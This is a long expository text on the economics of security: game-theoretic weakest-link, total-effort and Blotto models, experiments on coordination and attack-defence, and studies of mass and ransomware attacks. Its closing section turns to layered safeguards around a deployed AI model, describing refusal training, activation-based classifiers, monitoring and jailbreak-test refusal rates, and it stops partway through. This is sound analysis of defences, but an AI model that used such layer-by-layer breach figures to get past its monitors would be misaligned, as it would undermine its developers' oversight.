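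Backups help the defender. If a function has m interchangeable parts and any one of them can keep it running, the group counts as 1/m of a target instead of m targets, because the attacker has to beat every part while the defender can put all his force on one chosen at random. Giving each of the five targets one backup therefore reduces the count from 5 to 2.5 and raises the defender's expected payoff from 500 to 750, before subtracting the cost of the backups.

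### When both sides have a budget

Many defenders have a fixed budget to divide up. The mathematician Émile Borel described a game about dividing limited resources in 1921, and a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force gave it its usual name, Colonel Blotto. Two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. In the standard game, each player's score is the total value of the battlefields they win. In the weakest-link version, the defender has to win them all.

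Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, restate the equilibrium of the weakest-link version. If the defender has a budget of X, the attacker has Y and there are n components, the defender's chance of holding everything is

X/(2nY) if X < nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) if X ≥ nY.

With a single component, this is the formula for a plain contest between two budgets. Each additional component has the same effect as adding another Y to the attacker's budget, so with n components the defender fares as if the attacker had n times his actual budget.

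Suppose the defender's budget X and the attacker's budget Y are both 100, and there are n = 5 components. Then X is less than nY, which is 500, so the defender wins with probability 100/(2 × 5 × 100), or 10%. For the defender to win 90% of the time, the attacker's chance of winning, nY/(2X), must be 0.1. This requires X = 2,500, which is 25 times the attacker's budget.

| Components | Defender's chance with 100 against 100 | Budget needed to win 50% | Budget needed to win 90% |
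|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 25% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10% | 500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 5% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The budget needed for any given level of safety rises in proportion to the number of components. A defender who cuts five components to four needs 500 less to win 90% of the time.

These figures assume, unusually, that each side may exceed its budget on some occasions as long as it stays within budget on average. This version is called the General Lotto game. When the defender has 2,500 and the attacker 100, the attacker does nothing 80% of the time and otherwise attacks one random component with any amount up to 1,000. If he could never spend more than 100 at once, the defender could spend 100 on each of the five components, 500 in total, and never lose, because the defender wins ties. The requirement of 2,500 therefore applies to an attacker who can save up for a large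 strike.

The formula also assumes that the bigger spender always wins a component. If each component were a lottery instead, and neither side could exceed its budget, both would spread their money evenly. With 100 each and five components, the defender would hold each component with probability ½ and all five with probability 1/32, or about 3%. The defender would need about 4,700 to hold all five 90% of the time.

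The components are independent, so the outcome at each one depends only on what the two sides spend there. This assumption would fail if one firewall protected all five, which would help the defender, or if one stolen password opened three of them, which would help the attacker. The model also has only one round, so the attacker can't learn from a failed attempt.

Finally, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice. Paarporn and Marden measure the value of secrecy in the standard game, where each battlefield won counts separately. A defender with 200 units of resources against an attacker with 100 expects to keep 75% of the total value if his allocation is secret. If he has to commit all 200 publicly beforehand, he keeps 50%, because the attacker can see how much it takes to win each battlefield.

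An attacker who divides a budget between several defenders can give them a reason to help one another. Suppose Ada and Ben now run separate networks of equal value and, as in the standard game, each cares about the share of that value they keep. Ada has a budget of 100, Ben has 10 and their common attacker has 40. The attacker does best by sending about 32 against Ben and 8 against Ada, so Ada keeps 96% of her value and Ben keeps 16%. If Ada openly gives Ben 10, the attacker does best by sending all 40 against Ben. Ada then keeps everything, and Ben, who now has 20, keeps 25%. Before the gift, the attacker had so much more than Ben that extra spending against him gained little. After it, extra spending gains more against Ben than against Ada. A defender never gains by throwing away part of their own budget, and Paarporn and Marden report that such gifts help both defenders only for some combinations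 of budgets and values.

### Waiting to see what is attacked

Defenders can often repair a weakness after an attacker has exploited it. Böhme and Moore (2010) model this as an "iterated weakest link". A defender faces several threats, each with its own countermeasure. He can rank the threats by their expected cost to the attacker, but the true costs differ from his estimates by a random amount. The attacker knows the true costs. In every round the defender decides which threats to protect against, and the attacker then carries out the cheapest attack that is still possible, if it is profitable.

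Payment card fraud is an example. When a signature was enough to pay in a shop, shop payments were the weakest link. After British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, and so did losses from lost and stolen cards inside the UK, as the banks had predicted. But they didn't foresee how quickly fraudsters would switch to other targets. Criminals went on cloning British cards but used the copies at cash machines abroad that lacked the new protection. Losses from payments made without the card present, such as online purchases, rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then started giving customers readers that check the PIN for online payments too.

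Waiting to see where attackers strike can be cheaper than protecting everything at the start, which the banks could have done. Suppose a system has five possible openings, each of which costs 10 to close, and only two are worth attacking. The defender doesn't know which two, so protecting the system in advance means closing all five for 50. If each breach costs him 12, he can instead wait for the attacker to use the two openings and close each one afterwards, for a total of 2 × 12 + 2 × 10 = 44. Waiting costs more than closing all five once a breach costs more than 15, and it is a poor plan for any loss the defender couldn't recover from.

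Böhme and Moore calculate the best strategy for a company with a $1 million asset that returns 5%. The company faces 25 threats and loses $25,000 in each successful attack. The cheapest attack costs the attacker an expected $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more. The table compares a company that can invest only once with one that can add defences later. In it, σ measures how uncertain the company is about the costs of attack, and the return is net gain as a percentage of security spending.

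| σ | Invests once: defences | Rounds with an attack | Return | Can add later: defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

Without uncertainty, the company closes the eleven cheapest openings, which cost the attacker between $15,000 and $25,000. The twelfth would cost him $26,000, which is too much if he gains what the company loses. With a little uncertainty, a company that can invest only once buys an extra defence as a precaution. With a lot of uncertainty it buys none, because whatever it closes, a cheap opening probably remains. A company that can add defences later starts with fewer as uncertainty grows and learns from the attacks which ones it still needs. At σ = 1 it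 suffers attacks in more than twice as many rounds as the company that invests once, but earns a higher return on its security spending.

Böhme and Moore conclude that a breach isn't always a sign of bad engineering, since a sensible defender may let some attacks succeed. Their model counts only the defender's own costs. If a company's breaches harm other people, its best strategy may protect them too little, which may justify regulation. They also find that when defences require a large investment that can't be recovered, moderate uncertainty leads the company to protect more at the start.

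### Several attackers and several defenders

The self-insurance games of Grossklags, Christin and Chuang take the probability of an attack as given. *Blue versus Red*, by Fultz and Grossklags, instead models an attacker who chooses how many defenders to attack and how hard, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker gains whatever the defenders lose, but each attack increases his risk of a fine.

Under total effort, weakest link and best shot, everyone has the same level of protection, and the attacker does best to attack either all the defenders or none. Suppose each unprotected defender is worth 100 to him, the fine is 1,200 and each attack carries a 10% risk of getting caught. Attacking one defender brings in 100 and costs 120 in expected fines. With four he still loses about 13 on average, but with five he gains about 9, and with ten about 218. He therefore leaves a group of four alone but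 attacks everyone in a group of five, because his gains rise in proportion to the number of victims while he pays the fine at most once. Fultz and Grossklags suggest that a government could use this to set fines high enough to deter attackers, but a fine that protects a small network may not protect a larger one.

The results differ when defenders have their own levels of protection and the attacker targets the least protected. If protection also lowers the attacker's chance of success, attacking too many defenders would lead them all to protect themselves. Fultz and Grossklags find that the attacker then targets fewer defenders than in the other games, but with more force.

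An attacker may also gain by limiting his force. If protection costs a defender 50 and a full-force attack would cost her 100, she has no reason to protect herself against an attack at half force or less. Fultz and Grossklags describe equilibria in which the attacker limits his force in this way. But in their model his gains rise steadily with force, so once the defender has left herself unprotected, he would do better to attack at full force. Restraint makes sense only if she can see how hard he is attacking and react to it. Deterrence has a similar weakness, because defenders whose protection keeps the attacker away are tempted to stop paying for it. Fultz and Grossklags note that defenders can end up protecting themselves when nobody attacks, or failing to do so when somebody does.

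Restraint is harder with several attackers than with one. Suppose the defenders start to protect themselves only when the attackers' combined force exceeds 0.5. Fultz and Grossklags calculate combined force as 1 − (1 − a)^m, where m is the number of attackers and a is the force each one uses. One attacker can use the whole 0.5, but four can use only about 0.16 each, and five about 0.13. If there are ten defenders, each with 100 to lose, and every attacker expects to pay 150 in fines, then each of four attackers gains about 159 before fines and comes out slightly ahead. With five attackers, each gains only about 129 and would do better to stop. But if they all stopped, any one could start again alone and gain 500, or 350 after fines.

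When there are many attackers, they face much the same problem as defenders under best shot, where one person should act and nothing determines who. Fultz and Grossklags think this may explain some behaviour of real malware. The Netsky email virus removed a rival, Mydoom, from the computers it infected, and other malicious programs install security patches on a captured machine to keep competitors out. Some criminals control their captured machines centrally, so they can slow an attack down before users notice it. Others rent out captured machines to send spam or flood websites with traffic, which lets people who haven't captured any machines attack too.

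## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

Experimental economists test these models by having people play the games for real money. Small groups come fairly close to the predictions. Larger groups under the weakest-link rule often end up far below the outcome all their members would prefer.

### The three rules compared

Early experiments on public goods used the total-effort rule, and the players free rode far less than the theory predicted. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, suggested that the theory's assumption that contributions always add up might be wrong. They tested all three rules and expected the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

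When players chose in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions under all three rules. When they chose at the same time, by sealed bid, they moved only part of the way towards the theoretical ideal. Sealed bids are harder because each player has to guess the other's choice before working out the best reply, while a player who moves second already knows it.

Moving in turn can also reduce protection, as it did when Ben moved first under total effort and left the work to Ada. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues tested this with pairs of people in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (2009). With one set of payoffs, the pairs provided less when they moved in turn than when they chose at the same time, as the theory predicts. But where the theory predicted that the first mover would free ride, the two shared the work more equally. Perhaps some first movers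 are reluctant to leave everything to the other person, or some second movers refuse to make up the difference, in which case Ben could not count on Ada to supply her full 2.30.

Under total effort, people at first contribute much more than theory predicts, but they free ride more with repetition. In one experiment, each of five players had 50 tokens, and each token put into a common fund returned half a token to every player, so theory predicts that nobody contributes. In groups that stayed together, the average contribution fell from about 24 tokens in the first round to about 6 in the tenth.

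### Large groups and the weakest link

Varian expected people under the weakest-link rule to settle on the best of their many equilibria. The best-known test of this idea is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 people played a "minimum-effort game", in which all players simultaneously choose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player earns more when the lowest number in the group is higher, but earns less the further their own number is above that lowest number. There are seven equilibria in fixed choices, one for each number that everyone might choose. All the players would be best off if they chose 7.

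The large groups failed to coordinate on 7, and play in such groups typically falls to 1. To see why, suppose each player gets 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each point of the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents for each point of their own. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30. But a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only 10 cents, while a player who chooses 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do. If the others choose only 7s and 1s, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is at least one half. The table shows how likely each of the others must be to choose 7 for that chance to reach one half, if they choose independently.

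| Players in the group | Required chance that each other player chooses 7 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 6 | 87% |
| 15 | 95% |

A player in a group of 15 may therefore choose 1 while thinking that everyone else is very probably willing to choose 7. That one cautious choice lowers the group's minimum to 1, and the minimum rises again only if every player at the bottom chooses a higher number in the same round.

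Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that the players in these experiments were uncertain only about one another's choices. They could therefore fail to coordinate even if everyone understood the payoffs and no one wanted to exploit the others.

Small groups coordinate much better than large ones. Gillet and Van Vugt report that experiments with two players confirmed Hirshleifer's expectation of an efficient outcome, and that it also held up well with three players but less well in larger groups. Di Girolamo (2015) had groups of three or six play a minimum-effort game for ten rounds and also found that the smaller groups coordinated more easily.

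In Varian's model, a hundred identical defenders at their best equilibrium are as reliable as two. The experiments give reason to expect two defenders to reach that equilibrium, but not a hundred. Economists still disagree about how common such coordination failures are. Some treat them as a standard result, while others conclude that they are the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

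### What helps a group coordinate

The simplest remedy is a smaller group, but a company can't get the benefit just by dividing its staff into pairs. If a breach of any pair's computers still exposes the whole network, everyone depends on everyone else as before. The company would have to separate the pairs' networks too.

Another remedy is communication, which reliably raises contributions in total-effort experiments even though each player still gains by breaking a promise to contribute. There is reason to expect it to work at least as well under weakest link, where players who agree to choose 7 each want to keep the agreement as long as the others do. A player who secretly plans to choose 1 also has no reason to talk the others into choosing 7, because their higher numbers would earn him nothing, whereas a free rider under total effort gains from persuading others to contribute.

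Choosing whom to play with can also help. In jobs where output depends on the slowest worker, a bonus for high output may fail because workers fear that their colleagues won't respond to it. The bonus works better if people can choose whether to take a contract with high performance pay. Those who take it tend to be optimistic about the others, and they know that the others chose it too.

A price can have the same effect. In Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993), a market set a price for the right to take part in a coordination game, and players inferred from the price which equilibrium to expect. In the example above, everyone earns $1.00 if the whole group chooses 4. Someone who pays more than $1.00 for a place must therefore expect the group to choose at least 5. The other players can see the price and draw the same conclusion, which gives them a reason to choose a high number too.

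### Attacking and defending a network

*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* reports an experiment with 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each round paired an attacker with a defender, and both divided tokens among four targets without seeing the other's choice. The defender won 200 tokens if he held all four targets. The attacker won 40 or 80 tokens if he took at least one. Both lost whatever they spent.

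Half of the students played under the lottery rule that Clark and Konrad use. For the other half, the side with more tokens on a target won it, as in Kovenock and Roberson's model. Each student played 20 rounds at each value of the attacker's prize, met a randomly chosen opponent in every round and switched roles after ten rounds. The instructions did not mention attack or defence and called the targets "boxes".

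The table gives the predicted figure first in each cell and the observed figure second.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker's chance of winning | Attacker's tokens per target | Defender's tokens per target | Attacker hits at most one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52%, 51% | 3.2, 4.4 | 16.1, 19.4 | 0%, 54% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74%, 68% | 5.3, 7.8 | 13.1, 19.3 | 0%, 51% |
| More tokens win, 40 | 40%, 33% | 4.0, 4.4 | 20.0, 24.4 | 100%, 89% |
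| More tokens win, 80 | 69%, 68% | 6.3, 7.7 | 15.6, 15.8 | 100%, 81% |

The predictions of who would win were close, and under both rules attackers won more often when the prize was larger. Both sides spent more than predicted, by up to 47% under the lottery rule and up to 22% under the other, so players earned less than predicted in seven of the eight combinations of role, rule and prize. Defenders facing the larger prize under the lottery rule did worst. The model predicted that they would spend less than with the smaller prize and break even, but they spent about as much and lost an average of 14 tokens a round.

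Defenders did follow one of the theory's stranger predictions. When the attacker's prize is 80 and the side with more tokens on a target wins it, a defender should leave all four targets undefended 37.5% of the time and protect all four the rest of the time. The students left all four undefended 30% of the time and protected all four 62% of the time.

Attackers mostly struck one target or none under both rules, although under the lottery rule they should have attacked all four. They attacked all four in only 24% of rounds with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger. The experimenters suggest that attackers followed a rule of thumb. Since one success is enough to win, players find it natural to put everything on one target. This would explain the attackers' behaviour under both rules, so the close match with the prediction under the rule that more tokens win is weak evidence that they worked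 out the equilibrium.

Attackers lost less by putting everything on one target than the theory might suggest. The experimenters compared how much attackers' choices earned against the defenders' actual choices, leaving out attackers who spent more than twice the equilibrium amount. Under the lottery rule with the smaller prize, hitting one target earned 3.8 tokens on average and hitting all four earned 6.7. With the larger prize, the figures were 23.4 and 29.5. With the big spenders included, the gap almost disappears for the smaller prize, at 2.8 against 3.1, and reverses slightly for the larger one. Most of the big spenders with the larger prize had spread their tokens over all four targets, so spreading made it easier to waste tokens.

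In the version where more tokens win, attackers with the smaller prize stayed away in 28% of rounds, compared with a predicted 20%. Researchers on terrorism often attribute quiet periods to terrorists lacking the resources to attack all the time, but the experimenters point out that the two sides' strategies can also produce them. If so, a quiet month doesn't prove that the attacker has gone.

### When people misunderstand the game

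The students knew how their choices combined with those of other players, but many computer users probably don't. Grossklags and Johnson's *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game* adds such users to the weakest-link game with insurance. The model has one expert and several "naive" users, who compare the price of protection only with their own risk and ignore the effect of everyone else's choices. Each person's chance of being attacked is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and each chooses full protection, full insurance or neither.

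Suppose a successful attack costs 1,000, protection costs 50 and insurance costs 100. A naive user buys protection if her own chance of attack is at least 5%, so 95% of naive users protect themselves. The expert knows that one unprotected colleague makes her own protection useless. If she knows her own risk but not theirs, her best choice depends on the size of the group:

| People, including the expert | Chance that all the others protect | When the expert should buy protection |
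|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | risk above 5.3% |
| 10 | 63% | risk between 7.9% and 13.5% |
| 15 | 49% | never |

In a group of 15, the expert does nothing if her risk is below 10% and insures if it is above 10%, even though almost everyone around her pays for protection. The naive users think their spending makes them safe, but about half the time at least one of them leaves the network open.

But misunderstanding doesn't always make a group less safe. A naive user never abandons protection out of fear that others will, the fear that causes large groups to fail in minimum-effort games. In this example, ten naive users would all protect themselves about 60% of the time, whereas ten experts who expected one another to insure would never protect themselves.

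### From students to firms

The Purdue students earned an average of $25 each for about 80 minutes, including a $20 fee for taking part. The experimenters paid them for only four of their 40 rounds, at 26 tokens to the dollar, so a defender's prize was worth $7.69 in a round that counted. With so little at stake, students may not have thought hard about each choice, and a firm with millions to lose might be more careful. The amount they overspent is therefore a poor guide to how much a firm would. Defenders spent no less under the lottery rule when the attacker's prize doubled, and this result is more informative because it compares the same students under two conditions.

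Another objection is that choosing a number is too unlike working. Some experimenters therefore give people an actual task, arguing that the results will apply better outside the laboratory. Dutcher, Salmon and Saral (2020), in *Is “Real” Effort More Real?*, found little support for this argument and noted that the tasks in earlier studies had no cost of effort. Without such a cost, people have little reason to work less when the pay is low. In one such task, people drag sliders on a screen into position. Raising the pay from half a cent to eight cents per slider increased the average number they completed from 26.1 to only 27.3. Choosing a number with a price attached matches the models better, since they are about the cost of effort.

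The larger difference between the laboratory and a firm is what people can do about a careless colleague. Players in a minimum-effort game usually can't inspect, train or replace the person who chose 1, but a manager can check which computers lack an update and order someone to install it. The collapse of effort in large groups is therefore a better guide to separate companies that share a network than to a security team with a manager. The attack experiment also leaves out learning about a particular opponent, because the students were randomly matched with a new one in every round, while a real attacker can return to the same company and use what he learned last time.

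## Is ordinary computer security a weakest-link problem?

Much advice on computer security assumes, as in the game the Purdue students played, that an attacker needs only one opening and the defender has to close them all. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley quotes a popular textbook that calls this the "principle of easiest penetration". He also quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who says that a secure system must withstand even attacks its defender doesn't know about.

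Taken literally, the principle implies that closing nine of ten openings is worth no more than closing none. Herley doubts that anyone believes this, and the same textbook adds that protection should match the value of what it protects. He objects that a defender can't tell from such qualifiers when the strict rule stops applying or what to use in its place.

### Writing, testing and designing software

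Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, apply the weakest-link rule to some software tasks and not others. They write that a program's correctness can depend on the minimum effort, because the most careless programmer may introduce a vulnerability, while testing might depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. They also say that reliability can depend on the maximum effort. The usual example is design, where one excellent architect is worth more than several mediocre ones.

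Suppose ten programmers each have a 5% chance of leaving a serious hole in a program. The chance of at least one hole is 40%. With five programmers who each have a 2% chance, the chance is under 10%. If the company keeps the original ten but hires three testers, each of whom independently finds half of the holes, the chance that at least one hole survives is about 6%. In this example every programmer's mistakes count, and the most careless one decides the outcome only if he is much worse than the rest. Anderson and Moore were therefore right to use cautious verbs.

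### Why most users escape harm

The larger objection concerns the people who use the software. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 90% of users shared passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. If everyone were only as safe as their weakest point, criminals would hack most of these people regularly. But the paper also cites estimates that fewer than 5% of users lose control of an account each year.

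Part of the answer is a matter of counting. The Internet had about two billion users at the time and far fewer criminals, so most users could not have had an attacker studying them for weaknesses. Florêncio and Herley therefore model an attacker who sends the same attack to everyone he can reach and wants only money. His profit is

(1 − S)·(p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_N g_N) − C.

Here pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on user i, which falls as that user puts more effort into preventing it, and gᵢ is what the attacker gains if it works. S is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C is the cost of attacking all N users.

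The attack is worth launching only if this total is above zero. Every user's effort lowers the total, so the attacker faces a total-effort defence. If enough people make the effort, the attacker gives up, and careless users are spared too. This free riding helps explain why people are safe. Florêncio and Herley call the rule "non-linear", because effort beyond what it takes to resist the attack doesn't lower the attacker's return any further.

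An attacker targeting one particular person instead looks for the attack with the best chance of success for its cost, which is by definition that person's weakest link. A mass attacker can't afford to do this for everyone, because individual attention costs far more per person than a message sent to millions.

In Florêncio and Herley's model, even the least protected users are safe as long as there are too few of them to make the attack profitable, whereas in the weakest-target game the least protected player always suffers. Florêncio and Herley conclude that diversity matters more than strength. A population in which everyone has a bad password, but for a different reason, may be safer than one in which many people share a slightly better one.

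### One victim or a million

Suppose Ada uses her dog's name as her bank password and has $2,000 in the account. An attacker who knows this spends $50 worth of time finding out the dog's name and her username, empties the account and ends up $1,950 ahead.

Suppose he tries the same thing on a million strangers, using a program that costs him one cent per person, or $10,000. Florêncio and Herley assume that 1% of people use their dog's name as a bank password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Together, these percentages mean the attack succeeds on one account in a million. The attacker takes $2,000 from that account, for a net loss of $8,000. The table shows what happens if the three weaknesses are more common, with every account still holding $2,000.

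| Share of users with each weakness | Accounts opened | Takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | $2,000 | −$8,000 |
| 1.5% | 3.4 | $6,750 | −$3,250 |
| 2% | 8 | $16,000 | $6,000 |
| 3% | 27 | $54,000 | $44,000 |

The attack becomes profitable at about 1.7%. If other people's habits improve and the share falls from 2% to 1.5%, Ada goes from losing her savings to being left alone, although she has changed nothing.

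Banks can also reduce the attacker's takings by detecting and reversing fraudulent transfers. Florêncio and Herley treat the banks' checks as a best-shot defence, because any one check that detects the fraud is enough to stop it. If the bank stops nine transfers in ten, the attack loses money even at 3%. Competition reduces the takings further, because everyone who runs this program opens the same accounts and has to share the contents. In Florêncio and Herley's example, Ada's account holds $100 and a hundred attackers try the same trick, which leaves each of them an average of one dollar per million people attacked. That many attackers wouldn't stay in an unprofitable business. At 3% in the table, five could each cover their costs, and a sixth would make all of them lose money.

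The multiplication assumes that the three weaknesses are independent. They may not be, since someone who publishes a dog's name may also be more likely to use it as a password. If people who publish the name were five times as likely to use it, the attacker would open five accounts per million instead of one and break even. The argument still holds, but the number of profitable attacks depends heavily on how often one person has several bad habits. Florêncio and Herley chose their percentages for illustration.

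### Where the objection stops

Florêncio and Herley limit their claim to consumers and to attackers who want money and don't know their victims. They exclude targeted attackers, including the patient, well-resourced groups the industry calls "advanced persistent threats". They fully accept the weakest-link rule for someone such an attacker has chosen, and say that she can't safely neglect any defence.

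How many people this covers depends on how easily attackers can find victims worth targeting. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, also by Herley, argues that a targeted attacker needs value that is visible and concentrated among a few people. Otherwise he does better with a mass attack, whose costs barely rise with the number of people it reaches. In that case, Herley told Threatpost in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

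Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. A positive mammogram, after decades of research, is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Most people who would be profitable to attack are therefore safe, because attackers can't pick them out. A large company is much easier to pick out because its size is public, so the objection applies much less to it.

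The argument also doesn't cover attackers who don't want money. Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and then wiped his devices. They made no money, and Herley thinks they would have struggled to make any. But someone who wants revenge or attention doesn't need to profit from the average victim, so he can spend as long as he likes on one person.

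The third limit is the cost of attacking. Herley acknowledges that if attacks cost nothing, the profit condition rules out no attacks and the old rule returns. He argues that costs are never zero, because otherwise criminals would attack every target all the time and spam would swamp all other traffic. In the example, though, the cost only has to fall from one cent to a tenth of a cent per person for the attack to be profitable at 1%. In the blog post *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda argues that when the cost of attacking falls a thousandfold, choosing targets matters less than making many attempts.

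Attempting an attack can take little effort, but that doesn't make it easy to collect the money. A thief who steals a bank password usually needs a "money mule", a person who receives the stolen funds and sends them on in a way the bank can't reverse. Herley considers recruiting mules the real limit on this kind of theft. That limit doesn't apply to attackers who only want access, or who repeatedly attack a single shared target, as a crowd attacking one AI model does.

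### How few openings attackers use

Data from real networks show that attackers leave most openings alone. Luca Allodi's 2015 paper *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* used records of attacks from the security company Symantec's sensors. In almost every category of software, fewer than 10% of the exploited vulnerabilities accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. Allodi suggests that attackers are "work-averse" and keep using a method that works instead of developing a new one.

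In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra studied more than 400 million alerts from intrusion-detection systems at over 900 companies in 2006 and 2007. Many of the 1,201 vulnerabilities they followed had no recorded attacks. When someone made a vulnerability public immediately, instead of reporting it privately first, attacks spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more companies, but each company received slightly fewer attacks. They suggest that attackers were trying many companies quickly and moving on from those that already had countermeasures. They observed only attempts, not whether the attacks succeeded.

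This pattern is consistent with the weakest-link rule, because the attacker in Böhme and Moore's iterated weakest link also keeps to the cheapest opening until the defender closes it. Florêncio and Herley, however, predict that many unused openings would be unprofitable to attack, and so would stay unused, even if defenders closed the popular ones. Counting attacks can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to track what attackers do after defenders fix a popular vulnerability. Sensors that record mass attacks may also miss the rare attack on a chosen victim, and the case for the weakest-link rule is strongest for such attacks.

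### A minimum standard for every company

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has made attacks on companies much more profitable. Herley thought ransomware was one possible way to make money, though mainly from people without backups. He also cited a network of captured computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, put the yearly revenue of the largest ransomware groups at roughly $100 million. They simulate such groups attacking companies and conclude that security is a weakest-link game after all.

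Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation has 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers. Where they could, they fitted it to published data. Companies' wealth follows the revenues of the world's 1,000 most valuable firms, and a group starts with about a thousandth as much. Each company has a "posture", the probability that it stops an attack. Posture averages 0.28 at the start, a figure taken from a survey of how often organisations stopped ransomware before it encrypted their data. It rises with the share of its wealth that a company spends on security, quickly at first and then more slowly. They set the curve so that the typical spending of 1% a year gives the typical posture of 0.28. A third of the spending goes on equipment that lasts beyond the year and loses 40% of its value each round.

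In every round, each company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever gives it the lowest expected loss. Each group then meets 100 companies at random. It attacks a company if it expects to gain more than it risks and can afford the attempt, which costs more against wealthier companies. Hastings and Sethumadhavan set this cost so that groups initially spend about $1 for every $3 they take, in line with estimates for the Conti group.

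Companies that choose freely lose everything in all 100 runs. For a company worth $1 billion, the model's formulas give a ransom of about $2.0 million and recovery costs of about $3.1 million. Spending 1% of its wealth, or $10 million, would prevent at most $1.4 million of that loss in the same round at a posture of 0.28. Most companies therefore do nothing, which is the rational choice. But each ransom makes the attacking groups richer, so they can afford to attack larger companies later. The companies ignore this because they look only one round ahead.

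If every company must spend at least 1% on security in each round, the groups still survive on easy victims for about 700 rounds, by which time the companies have used up their wealth, mostly on security. At 2%, the average posture passes 0.70 within about ten rounds and attacks stop. The companies keep a sizeable part of their wealth and spend less on security in total than at 1%, because the game is much shorter. Higher minimums also stop the attacks but waste more money. Requiring insurance instead makes almost no difference, since the groups collect their ransoms whoever bears the loss.

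Hastings and Sethumadhavan call weakest link, which they did not build into their simulation as a rule, an emergent property, because weak companies fund the groups that eventually defeat strong ones. This makes companies depend on each other's security, but the rule for attackers doesn't look like weakest link. A group can't see how well a company protects itself before attacking, so it relies on its estimate, p, of the average posture. It expects to win a share 1 − p of the ransom and to lose 0.857p of it, so attacking pays only while p is below about 0.54. Steady spending of 2% gives a posture of about 0.71, which is above that limit, while 1% leaves it well below.

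By the same formulas, nearly a quarter of the companies could spend nothing while the others spent 2%, and the average would still be above 0.54. Under a true weakest-link rule, one company that spent nothing would undo everyone else's work. Hastings and Sethumadhavan don't test this, because their minimum applies to every company at once. Their result is closer to Florêncio and Herley's total-effort rule, but on the other side of the threshold. Careless companies keep attacks profitable below the threshold, which harms careful companies too, while above it there are enough careful companies to make attacks unprofitable and protect the careless ones.

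The 2% figure is less certain than the mechanism. The simulation stops after 50 rounds without an attack. Spending 2% a round leaves a company with 36% of its wealth after 50 rounds, but almost nothing after 700. The result therefore depends partly on companies no longer having to pay once the game ends. Their wealth also never grows in the main runs. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let it grow by 1% a round, companies outgrew their losses even though their average posture fell to zero. They draw no strong conclusions from that test, and they don't claim that the simulation's numbers match the real world's. The case for some minimum standard is stronger, because a company that ignores the ransoms it hands to criminals will spend too little from everyone else's point of view.

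The two studies also leave open what happens inside a company. Hastings and Sethumadhavan represent a company's whole defence as one number, but an intruder who has chosen that company can still look for its least protected entry point. Each company's security may therefore depend on its weakest point, while the average across companies determines whether crime is worthwhile. If so, a spending quota is a poor standard, since a company can meet it and still leave its easiest entry point open. Requiring companies to close the few entry points that attackers use most would raise the average more cheaply, at least until attackers found others that were as profitable.

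## Which rule describes a stack of AI safeguards?

A company that sells access to an AI model usually has several safeguards to prevent harmful answers. An attack has to get past all of them, so they are more like several locks on one door than like the separate companies in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation. A second safeguard may add a lot of protection or almost none, depending on how many of the attacks that get past the first one it stops.

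### The layers around a deployed model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards around GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for cyberattack skills on its own risk scale. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate classifiers, programs that sort activity into acceptable and unacceptable, check how people use it. Some of them use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it answers. OpenAI also looks for abuse after the fact and acts to disrupt it. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of requests and monitors more of their activity.

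OpenAI tested the refusal layer with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the breach probability of that one layer fell from 0.41 to 0.085 on this test.

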